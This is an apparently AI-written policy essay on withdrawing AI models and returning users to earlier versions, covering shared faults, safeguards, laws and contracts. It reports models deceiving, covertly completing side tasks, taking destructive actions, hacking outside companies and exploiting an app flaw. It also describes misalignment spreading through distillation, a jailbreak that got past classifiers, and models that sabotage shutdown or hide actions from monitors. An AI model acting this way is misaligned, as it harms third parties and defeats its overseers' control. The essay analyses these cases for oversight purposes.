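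When Anthropic released Fable 5, it reported that the model handled most sensitive topics about as well as earlier models but did worse in some conversations about suicide and self-harm. A counselling charity might have been safer staying on Opus 4.8, even though Fable 5 was more capable.

Developers and their customers sometimes disagree about whether a model has a fault. In November 2026 a user complained publicly that Claude models sabotage machine-learning research. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company does not degrade answers about such research "at serving time", but had limited some AI research skills while training Fable 5.2 (Pearl, 2026, *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'*). A limit set during training is in the weights, so a researcher who wants those skills needs a different version. Fable 5.1 should have them if the limit was new in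 5.2.

### One step back from Opus 4.6

Going back one version can fix some faults, keep others and bring back old ones. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) compares Claude Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.5 and other earlier models. The failure rates in the last row come from *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, hugobowne's digest of Anthropic's later tests of Claude Mythos Preview.

| Behaviour | Opus 4.6 beside earlier models | Likely effect of returning to Opus 4.5 |
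|---|---|---|
| Deceiving others when told to pursue one narrow goal | More willing | Less of it |
| Overeager steps while operating a computer through its screen | Moderately more | Less of it |
| Completing a suspicious side task unnoticed, when told to | Much better at it | Less of it, because the ability is weaker |
| Small amounts of help with serious crimes while operating a computer | Elevated in both Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | No clear change |
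| Inventing a result when a tool fails | Much like other recent models | No clear change |
| Failing a test of destructive actions | 8.2%, against 25.0% for Opus 4.5 | Three times as many failures |

Whether Opus 4.5 is safer therefore depends on what the customer lets it do. If the insurer's model only labels letters, almost none of these rows matter. If it also deletes duplicate files from the claims records, the last row matters most, and going back to Opus 4.5 would be riskier.

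### How successive versions come to share a fault

Anthropic's February report argues that Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to have dangerous hidden goals, partly because its training and abilities are so close to those of Opus 4.5, which many people had used without warning signs. This is a reasonable argument, but if Opus 4.6 did turn out to have such a goal, the same closeness would be a reason to suspect Opus 4.5 as well. The more alike two versions are, the less likely it is that going back to the older one would avoid the newer one's faults.

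Anthropic allows for an exception in which someone tampers with the training data and gives a new version a fault that its predecessor lacks, even if nothing else has changed. Rollback would work very well against such sabotage if the tampering began with the new version.

An earlier model can also pass its faults to later versions, because developers use existing models to produce training material for new models. Anthropic says it uses Opus 4.6 heavily for generating data, among other jobs. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) studies how a "student" model picks up misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour its developer did not intend, from a "teacher" model through training data that looks harmless. In one method, the student copies the teacher's answers. In another, called on-policy distillation, the student writes its own answers and the teacher supplies only the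 training signal. Misalignment passed on more strongly through on-policy distillation than through copying. A developer could therefore screen everything the old model wrote and still pass on the old model's faults through the training signal.

Faults can also grow from one round of training to the next. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers repeatedly trained a model on its own outputs, always using the current version as the teacher. The model became steadily more willing to comply with harmful requests. When the researchers kept the original model as the teacher instead, compliance did not rise. They also tested the misaligned models on tasks unrelated to safety, including 541 instruction-following prompts, and concluded that standard tests of general ability might not reveal the problem.

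If commercial models drifted in this way, each version would be a little worse than the last, and going back one step would reduce the fault without removing it. Commercial models may not drift this way, since these are laboratory experiments in which researchers set out to produce misalignment. Neither experiment measures how often a commercial model shares a fault with its predecessor.

### The disputed demonstration

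Anthropic tried the disputed hacking task on other models besides Opus 4.8 and Haiku 4.5. It found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could also identify the vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the demonstration. The eight models it names are five Claude models, two OpenAI models, and Kimi K2.7.

This is the developer's own finding, and it does not resolve the concern of officials who were worried about Mythos-level ability. They were worried about what else people might get out of the much stronger model behind Fable's safeguards, so it did not matter to them that Haiku 4.5 could perform one task.

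Anthropic responds by distinguishing minor jailbreaks from narrow harmful ones and from universal ones, which unlock a whole class of dangerous behaviour. It says that Amazon's jailbreak worked only on requests that are probably harmless but that Fable's classifiers block as a safety margin.

If Anthropic's comparison is right, Opus 4.8 shows the disputed behaviour too, so moving users to it did not remove that behaviour. Anyone who thought the demonstration itself dangerous should have wanted Opus 4.8 withdrawn as well. The suspension did remove Mythos-level hacking ability, which is a different danger and a better reason for going back to the earlier model.

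Even then, the earlier model has to be old enough to be significantly worse at hacking. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 at least matches Mythos 5 across its internal hacking tests and substantially outperforms Opus 5 on almost all the tests it published. A government alarmed by Mythos 5.1's hacking ability would therefore probably gain little by sending users back to Mythos 5. Sending them back to Opus 5 would reduce the danger, but security teams would lose the ability they had chosen Mythos for.

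### The odds of escaping a shared fault

Suppose there is a 60% chance that a newly discovered fault is also in the previous version. Rolling back would then fail to remove the fault 60% of the time.

Going back further makes it more likely that the fault is gone, but the older model can do less. Suppose that when a version has the fault, there is a 60% chance that the one before it does too, and that when a version lacks the fault, all earlier ones do as well. The chance that the fault remains after going back *k* versions is then 0.6^*k*. If each step back also removes a tenth of the work that the model can do, the fraction left after *k* steps is 0.9^*k*.

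| Versions back | Chance the fault remains | Share of the work it can do | Chance of no fault × share of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 90% | 0.36 |
| 2 | 36% | 81% | 0.52 |
| 3 | 22% | 73% | 0.57 |
| 4 | 13% | 66% | 0.57 |
| 5 | 8% | 59% | 0.54 |

The last column shows how much work the user can expect from each version, counting a faulty model's work as worth nothing. It is highest three or four versions back. Beyond that, the loss in ability outweighs the better chance of avoiding the fault.

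Many faults make a model do more harm than good. If a faulty model does as much harm as the withdrawn model did good, the score becomes the last column minus the chance that the fault remains. Going back one version then scores 0.36 − 0.60 = −0.24, which is worse than having no model, and the best choice becomes going back five versions, which scores 0.47.

Real versions aren't so evenly spaced. If several models share an early stage of training and the fault came from that stage, switching between them would not help. The user would have to return to a model from before that stage, however far back that is.

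Fortunately, the developer doesn't have to rely on odds alone. By the time it withdraws a model, it usually knows what the fault looks like and can test the predecessor for it. Suppose the test finds the fault nine times in ten when it is there, and never raises a false alarm. If the previous version passes, the chance that it has the fault anyway is

(0.6 × 0.1) / (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4) = 13%.

That is the same as going back four versions without a test, but it loses a tenth of the work instead of a third. If the previous version fails, the developer can try the one before it.

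### When the older model behaves worse

Developers have spent years training misbehaviour out of their models, so returning to an earlier version can bring some of it back. Anthropic says that frontier models took harmful actions in its earlier experiments, which used invented scenarios involving blackmail, corporate espionage and murder, and that it has since made substantial progress on the blackmail tests. In September 2026 it reported that Opus 5.5 did better than recent Claude models on nearly every measure in an automated audit of about 2,000 scenarios (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*). But newer models are not always better behaved. GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved the same month, was more prone to deception than the models before it.

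Claude Opus 4.6 is an example of an older, widely used model with a reported safety gap. In *When AI Fails, Who Decides Whether to Pull the Plug?*, Scott cites reports from August 2026 that it produced sexually explicit content, which Anthropic's rules forbid, in ten out of ten direct requests in tests by the news site TechCrunch. Ten requests is a small sample, but it is enough to rule out a rare lapse, because even a model that complied 74% of the time would comply with all ten in only about one in twenty such tests. Scott adds that Opus 4.6 handled roughly 1.17 million API requests on a single day that month, and that a researcher who reported the gap to Anthropic got only automated replies.

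Scott implies that newer releases have closed the gap but gives no comparable figure for them, so nobody can tell whether a customer who returns to Opus 4.6 would bring back a fault that the newer model has fixed or keep one that it still has.

Opus 4.6 can also misbehave when it acts for a user. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 4.6 Found a Gym API Flaw* (2026) reports that the security company Aikido built an imitation gym-booking application with two weaknesses, modelled on a real incident in Australia. Aikido connected an AI assistant running Opus 4.6 to the application, and the assistant exploited a flaw in nine out of ten tests.

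Criminals also use the older models. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (September 2026) describes the most notable misuse the company had found. The cases involved Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and only one involved a Fable- or Mythos-class model. This might mean that Fable's stricter safeguards work, but Fable was also newer, more expensive and less popular, so criminals may have tried it less often.

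### Different models, different protections

Anthropic protects its models at different levels, called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). The February risk report lists these levels for one danger, the misuse of models to make known chemical or biological weapons.

| | ASL-2 | ASL-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Models in February 2026 | Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4, Haiku 3.5, Opus 3 and less capable legacy models | Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 |
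| Training to refuse harmful requests | Yes | Yes |
| Classifiers that block dangerous answers as the model writes them | Not among the listed protections | Yes |
| Protection of the weights against theft | Baseline | Stronger |

A model's safety level depends on how capable it is rather than how old it is. Haiku 4.5 came out after Sonnet 4.5 but has a lower level because it is less capable. To judge the danger, Anthropic ran trials in which people had two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25%. Those who also had Sonnet 4 scored 42%, and those with Opus 4 scored 63%, although they all still made critical errors. Anthropic decided it could still rule out the need for ASL-3 with Sonnet 4, but no longer with Opus 4.

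A lower level therefore doesn't imply neglect, and a weak model with light protection may well be safer than a strong one with heavy protection. But ability is a matter of degree, and on one set of virology tasks Haiku 4.5 scored 0.76, just under Anthropic's ASL-3 threshold of 0.8. If Anthropic had sent all its customers back to Haiku 4.5, it would have been relying on that small margin with many more people using the model.

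Haiku 4.5 was the only model in the table at the lower level, ASL-2, that any developer could still call on Anthropic's API in early December 2026. The problem would be greater with stored models, since most of the oldest ones were at ASL-2. Adding a new classifier to a restored model would not change how the model itself was trained to refuse. Old models can also come with features that the developer has since removed for safety. With Opus 4.6, for example, Anthropic dropped an API feature that had been a significant route to misuse on earlier models.

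A high level on paper also doesn't guarantee that the protections are running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports a gap that Anthropic disclosed that August. From May 2025 to April 2026, its biological classifiers did not run on the platforms where about 50,000 contractors rated and talked to its models, because a setting meant only for internal use had switched them off. Anthropic later raised its estimate of the risk in February from "very low" to "low".

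Rolling back to an earlier model would not have closed that gap, because the fault was in the platform and not in any one model. Turning the classifiers back on fixed it. Before moving users to an earlier model, a developer should send it some requests that its classifiers ought to block, and check that they do.

### What going back cannot undo

Going back to an earlier model changes which model answers future requests, but it doesn't undo what the withdrawn model has already done. On 10 August 2026, the office of Rep. Casar (2026) published a letter from members of Congress to Anthropic about three incidents in which Anthropic's models had hacked outside companies without Anthropic's knowledge. Even if Anthropic had replaced those models within the hour, the companies would still have had to investigate the break-ins. If Fable 5.2 had been misreading the insurer's letters, the misfiled ones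 would stay where they were until someone sorted them again. Sorting them is much easier if the insurer has recorded which model labelled each letter.

The contractor gap shows the work involved. The setting that switched off Anthropic's classifiers had also switched off the logging of suspicious chats, so the company could check for misuse only because it had kept the raw transcripts. The Next Web reports that Claude Sonnet 5 checked what people had written in about 133 million exchanges and flagged 1,197 transcripts. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate attempts to test the models' defences. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

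Unfinished jobs are a particular problem, because the older model inherits whatever the newer one has done so far. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar test, in which researchers gave models a record of a task where misbehaviour had already begun and counted how often they avoided continuing it. Claude Haiku 4.5 avoided it about 92% of the time, but Claude 3 Haiku only about 58%. A model's release date predicted its result better than its size did.

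Most of the models rarely pointed out the earlier misbehaviour, even when they stopped it. Opus 4.5 did so most often, at about 48%, while most were below 10%. A company that hands a half-finished job to an earlier model should therefore have a person check the work first, or restart it.

A rollback does not affect stolen weights. The developer can stop serving the model, but the thief can keep running it without the developer's classifiers. Anthropic believes most attackers would find it difficult to steal the weights of its ASL-3 models, but it excludes sophisticated insiders and state-backed attackers from that claim.

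The model's past outputs also stay in circulation. Only one case in Anthropic's September report involved a model of the Fable or Mythos class, and it was illicit distillation, in which someone trains another model to imitate the original. Withdrawing the original would stop people from collecting more of its answers, but anyone who already had some could keep training on them.

The developer may have the same problem with its own data. If it used the withdrawn model's answers to train the next version, the fault could reappear in that version months after the rollback. The developer would therefore have to find and remove those answers before training again.

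## Who can order a return to an earlier version

A rollback requires stopping the new model, keeping the old one available and moving users to it, and whoever can do one of these often can't do the others. In June 2026, for example, the US government barred Anthropic from offering Claude Fable 5 to foreigners, Anthropic kept Claude Opus 4.8 running, and customers edited their own code to call it.

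A developer can order a return to an earlier version on its own service. When OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update in April 2025, it needed nobody's permission to return everyone in ChatGPT to the previous version. Developers have less control elsewhere. Cloud companies set their own dates for retiring models, and a business that calls a model by name through an API has to change the name in its own code, unless the developer redirects that name to a different version.

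Governments can usually only stop a model, not order a return to an earlier one. Customers can move their own applications to an earlier version, and a few have enough bargaining power to get a promise that the old model will stay available.

### What developers have planned

*Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) is an early and unusually detailed proposal for dealing with a model that turns out to be dangerous after release. Its measures range from blocking particular users to shutting the model down. In one example, a developer learns that someone has used its model to design a dangerous new pathogen. The developer calls an emergency meeting, keeps the model running only for a list of safety-critical customers, and moves everyone else to the previous generation until it has fixed the problem.

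The most sensitive customers can keep the dangerous model because the developer knows who they are, they are unlikely to be designing pathogens, and interrupting an emergency service could lead to deaths. If the fault made the model unreliable rather than easy to misuse, these customers would be the first to move. For such cases, O'Brien and colleagues suggest switching to a previous model, ordinary software or human operators, and want contracts to require a backup plan. They add that earlier versions may share the fault, so a developer may have to withdraw them too if it is unclear whether going back would solve the problem.

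They leave each company to decide who can order a return to an earlier version, but offer some examples from other industries. At Toyota, any worker on the production line can pull a cord to halt it, but restarting it can require more people. When vaccine makers paused COVID-19 trials because participants had fallen ill, safety boards investigated and regulators reviewed the boards' recommendations before the trials resumed.

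A rollback stops the new model and sends many more people to the older one. A sensible arrangement would let any engineer on duty stop the new model, but require a small group to approve the return to the older model after testing it for the same fault.

Later proposals and policies dealt mainly with stopping the use of a model. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) included the same measures, from user restrictions to shutdown, in a broader security scheme. By December 2025, twelve companies had published safety policies, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contained the clearest promise of a rollback. If Anthropic could not make a dangerous model safe enough in time, it would withdraw the model and deploy one below the danger threshold in its place.

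A company can rewrite such a policy whenever it likes, as Anthropic did in February 2026. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

The policies are also vague. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve developers' policies and found it difficult to predict from them what a company would do. The median score was about 18%, and a developer that adopted the best practice of every competitor would score 54%.

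Even an imperfect policy can have some effect. In summer 2026, OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out that the model had reached the "critical" risk level in its own framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. But OpenAI was rewriting that framework at the time, so customers could not assume the same threshold would apply to the next model.

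In August 2026 Guidelight AI Standards, an outside group, graded five developers on their published plans for containing a model that acts against its maker. Scott reports that OpenAI came first with 3 out of 5. This was mainly because it had paused some work and described its steps, which included raising alerts within 30 minutes and pausing activity when staff could not quickly rule out a false alarm. Anthropic and Meta scored lowest, and Guidelight found no evidence that Meta had a plan.

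A company can have a plan that it keeps private, so Guidelight's chief scientist, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, goes a little too far in thinking that a developer without a public plan is "winging it". The grades also cover only part of what a rollback needs. As Scott describes it, Guidelight wanted to know what a developer would cut off and when it would take the model fully offline. A company could answer both questions well without knowing which model its customers would use instead.

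Developers have a legal reason to stay vague. Scott cites TechCrunch, where a lawyer said that a very specific promise can become a deceptive-marketing claim if the company fails to keep it. This risk is a drawback of asking for detailed plans, but it also makes them worth having, because the insurer from the earlier examples can rely more on a promise that would be expensive to break.

### What governments can order now

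The June order was based on export controls, which restrict who may receive certain goods, software and technology. Under these rules, giving a foreign national access inside the United States can count as an export (a *deemed export*), so the order could reach Anthropic's own foreign employees. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), advice to companies from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes the order as the first known use of these powers against a particular frontier model.

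Export controls are a poor tool for organising a rollback. Officials can use them to forbid Anthropic to supply a model to certain people, but not to make it supply a different one. They also do little about a fault that mainly harms Americans. If Fable 5 had been giving American patients the wrong doses, cutting off foreigners would not have stopped most of the harm.

Critics of the order had broader objections. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* quotes Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, who called the order "baffling". The administration had loosened controls on selling advanced chips to China, yet it cut off allied governments, many of which were already using Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, thought Anthropic had invited regulation with its warnings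 but still saw the order as a significant escalation in the politicisation of AI. The essay itself objects that the United States had no binding framework with a clear process, and so might revoke access case by case.

Officials could fairly reply that Congress had given them no law designed for withdrawing a dangerous model. But the lack of a process makes it harder for customers to plan. The insurer could return to Opus 4.8 in June because the government's order did not cover that model, but it could not have known this beforehand. A published standard for withdrawal would let customers judge whether the same order was likely to cover their backup.

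The European Union has a more suitable power. Under Article 93 of its AI Act, the European Commission can require the developer of a general-purpose model to comply with the law, to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. If a developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

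Article 93 does not include a duty to keep an earlier model available among its measures, but such a duty could arise from a developer's own offer. Before ordering anything, the Commission can hold talks with the developer, and if the developer offers a way to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that offer binding. A developer could offer to move its European users to an earlier model and keep that model running while it repaired the new one.

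US states have mostly chosen to require disclosure from AI developers. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus that developers should be required to adopt and publish safety frameworks. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish such a framework and report serious incidents. New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Neither law requires developers to keep earlier versions of a model.

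SB 53 could still help indirectly, because California can fine a large developer that breaks its own framework. If Anthropic promised in its framework to keep the previous version live for six months after each release, the state could enforce that promise. The fine is at most $1 million per violation, though, which is little compared with what a frontier developer earns.

### The bills before Congress

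Of the pending US bills, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) comes closest to rollback, in one clause. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The bill would require large developers to be able to stop a model, cut off its users and shut it down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to do so after a serious incident.

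The bill uses O'Brien and colleagues' term "deployment corrections" for a graduated set of responses, one of which is moving an operation that depends on the model to "a backup system or an earlier version". The Secretary would have to consider this response when writing the rules, but would not have to include it. The bill doesn't require anyone to keep an earlier version running, or even to keep its weights.

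A company that receives an order would have to preserve the weights of the model it has just stopped. That would keep the weights investigators need, but the company could still delete the predecessor's weights, which users would need to return to the earlier model. At least while the duty lasted, it would also rule out Haggstrom's remedy of destroying an extremely dangerous model's weights.

The Secretary could perhaps order a rollback anyway. The bill allows any action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, and says only that this may include the listed ways of stopping a model. A company that ignored an order would face a penalty of up to $20 million a day. But a developer couldn't carry out an order to move users to a version it no longer had.

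Many withdrawals would fall outside the bill. The Secretary could act only after one of these had happened outside testing:

- The model sabotaged an instruction to shut it down.
- It hid its abilities, intentions or actions from the systems monitoring it.
- It did something unintended that killed at least ten people or caused at least $100 million in damage.
- It pursued a goal that its developer or operator had not intended.

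Amazon's jailbreak of Fable 5 would probably not have qualified, because a person was misusing the model and nobody reported damage on that scale. GPT-4o's flattery might have counted as an unintended goal, but only on a generous reading.

The bill covers a company only if it earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. If "the technology" means one particular model, the bill would not apply to models released this year, because they earned nothing last year. The Secretary could fix this by rule, but Congress could fix it more simply before passing the bill.

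A developer that thought an order was mistaken would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the Secretary would have five days to answer. The order would stay in force during that time, so even a plainly mistaken one could last a week, or much longer if the developer had to go to court. If no earlier version were still in service, the insurer's letters would pile up the whole time.

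Three newer proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three and mentions no duty to keep a predecessor model. The original FRONTIER Act appears to have had no such duty either. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists the act's requirements, which cover documents, audits, incident reports and risk assessments.

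| Law or proposal | Status in early December 2026 | What officials can or could do | Duty to keep an earlier version available |
|---|---|---|---|
| US export controls | In force | Bar foreign nationals from a model | None |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | In force | Restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None, but a developer's offer can become binding |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Fine a developer that breaks its own framework | None |
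| New York's RAISE Act | Starts in January 2027 | Enforce safety plans and incident reporting | None |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced in July 2026 | Order a shutdown after a serious incident | None; rule-writers must consider rollback |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Proposed | Block dangerous models | None found |
| MONITOR Act | Proposed | Refuse approval before release | None found |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Block releases; issue emergency halting orders | None found |

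Under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary's power to issue halting orders would begin almost at once, while most other measures, including the new safety standards for developers, would take effect after 18 months. If Congress wanted to require developers to keep earlier models, it would make sense for that duty to start at the same time as the power to issue halting orders.

The MONITOR Act could delay a rollback because it would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. If the regulator treated the return of a stored model as a new release, users might have to wait for approval during an emergency. Congress could avoid this by letting the regulator approve a fallback together with each new model.

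Congress may not pass any of these proposals soon. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported in September that senators did not expect Kennedy's separate bill or two rival AI bills to advance. The three December proposals are more detailed, but only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican backer.

### What customers can bargain for

The US government is also a customer, and in that role it has sought a power that its export controls do not give it. A week before the Fable order, it issued a national security memorandum, NSPM-11. According to an essay in Just Security, the memorandum tells national security agencies to make sure, by contract or other means, that no company can disable, degrade or materially change an AI system the armed forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. The essay notes the irony that the government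 then made Anthropic do to US allies what it would not let a vendor do to the United States.

A clause like that protects the military from a vendor that wants to cut it off, but it could also delay a necessary withdrawal. Suppose Anthropic discovered on a Friday night that a model in military use was making up results when its searches failed. It could move its ordinary customers to an earlier model within hours, but would need official approval to do the same for the armed forces. A better contract would name the earlier model and an officer who can approve the switch at any hour.

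European financial firms have bargaining power with technology suppliers because the law requires them to secure certain contract terms. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. For technology services that support critical or important functions, a firm must have a tested exit plan, and its contract must require the supplier to keep the service going during a transition period.

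If the insurer is in the EU and its letter-sorting counts as an important function, it can ask Anthropic or a cloud company for a transition period. But DORA is mainly about leaving a supplier, and doesn't require the supplier to keep any particular model version. A contract could comply by continuing "the service" with whichever model the supplier chose. The insurer should therefore ask for a specific earlier model to be named in the contract, and check whether the transition period still applies when a government has ordered the withdrawal.

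O'Brien and colleagues recommend contract terms that allow a developer to restrict or withdraw a dangerous model, while customers want the service to continue. Both could accept a contract that lets the developer withdraw any model immediately but requires it to keep the previous model available for some months, unless that model has the same fault. A large bank might negotiate such a term, but a small firm that signs up on a website has to accept the standard terms.

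Even when an earlier model is still available, a customer may need permission from its own staff to use it. Greenberg Traurig advises companies to check their internal policies, promises to clients, data rules and validation procedures before sending work to a substitute model. It also recommends recording when access stopped and which model took over. The insurer could get Opus 4.8 approved as a backup now, so that its compliance department doesn't have to decide at short notice.

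### Whether a way back makes developers more careful

A developer able to withdraw a model may not want to. O'Brien and colleagues warn that a shutdown can break customers' applications and send them to competitors, so a cautious company may fall behind a careless one. They expect the problem to grow as more people use a model for more sensitive work. Their examples of past shutdowns are Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which lasted 16 hours, and Meta's science model Galactica, which lasted three days. Few customers could have come to depend on either model by then, as with Fable 5 and the GPT-4o update, so these cases are weak evidence of what a developer would do once a model had been in use for a year.

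User protest adds to the pressure on developers. In August 2025, complaints made OpenAI return GPT-4o to ChatGPT within days. Investors may add more pressure, since both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public in 2026. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that market pressures would help determine how long and how thorough any pause is. But he also thought OpenAI would have lost more of its researchers without its summer pause, so carrying on can harm a developer too.

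Withdrawing a model costs less if an earlier version is still in service, which should make developers more willing to withdraw a model they suspect is faulty. Suppose withdrawal costs the developer $100 million if customers have no earlier version to return to and $20 million if they do, while leaving a faulty model in service would eventually cost $200 million. Without an earlier version, the developer should expect to save money by withdrawing the model only if it thinks the chance of a fault is above 50% (100/200), but having one lowers that threshold to 10% (20/200).

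The same saving can also encourage riskier releases. Suppose the developer would gain $10 million by skipping a month of testing, and *p* is the chance that the model then has a fault that forces a withdrawal. If the cost of withdrawal is its only concern, it will skip the testing whenever

*p* × (cost of withdrawal) < $10 million.

The developer accepts a risk of up to 10% that a new model is faulty when there is no predecessor to return to, and up to 50% when there is one. If a faulty model does $50 million of damage to other people before the developer withdraws it, the expected damage at those limits rises from $5 million to $25 million.

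O'Brien and colleagues write that, for customers in some areas, relying on a fallback could be riskier than limiting the AI's role in the first place. Their example is the decision to launch a nuclear weapon. A general who knows that an earlier model is available might be more willing to use an AI system in that decision, where a single mistake could be irreversible.

There is little direct evidence that having an earlier model to return to makes developers reckless. OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, even though GPT-6 Astra was already in service as a safe fallback. One case can't settle the question, and GPT-6.1 Astra had done badly enough in testing that releasing it might have been embarrassing as well as dangerous. Developers are likely to be more tempted to release a risky model when the warning signs are faint.

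Making developers pay for the damage would be a better way to encourage caution than deleting old models, which would mostly hurt users. In the example above, a developer that had to pay the $50 million as well as the $20 million would skip the testing only if *p* were below about 14% (10/70), and it would still have the predecessor. Of the December proposals, the SAFE AI Act comes closest to this. Hashim and colleagues report that it would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. That would cover a company that a model had hacked, but might not cover the insurer, which is a customer, if the model had only misread its letters.
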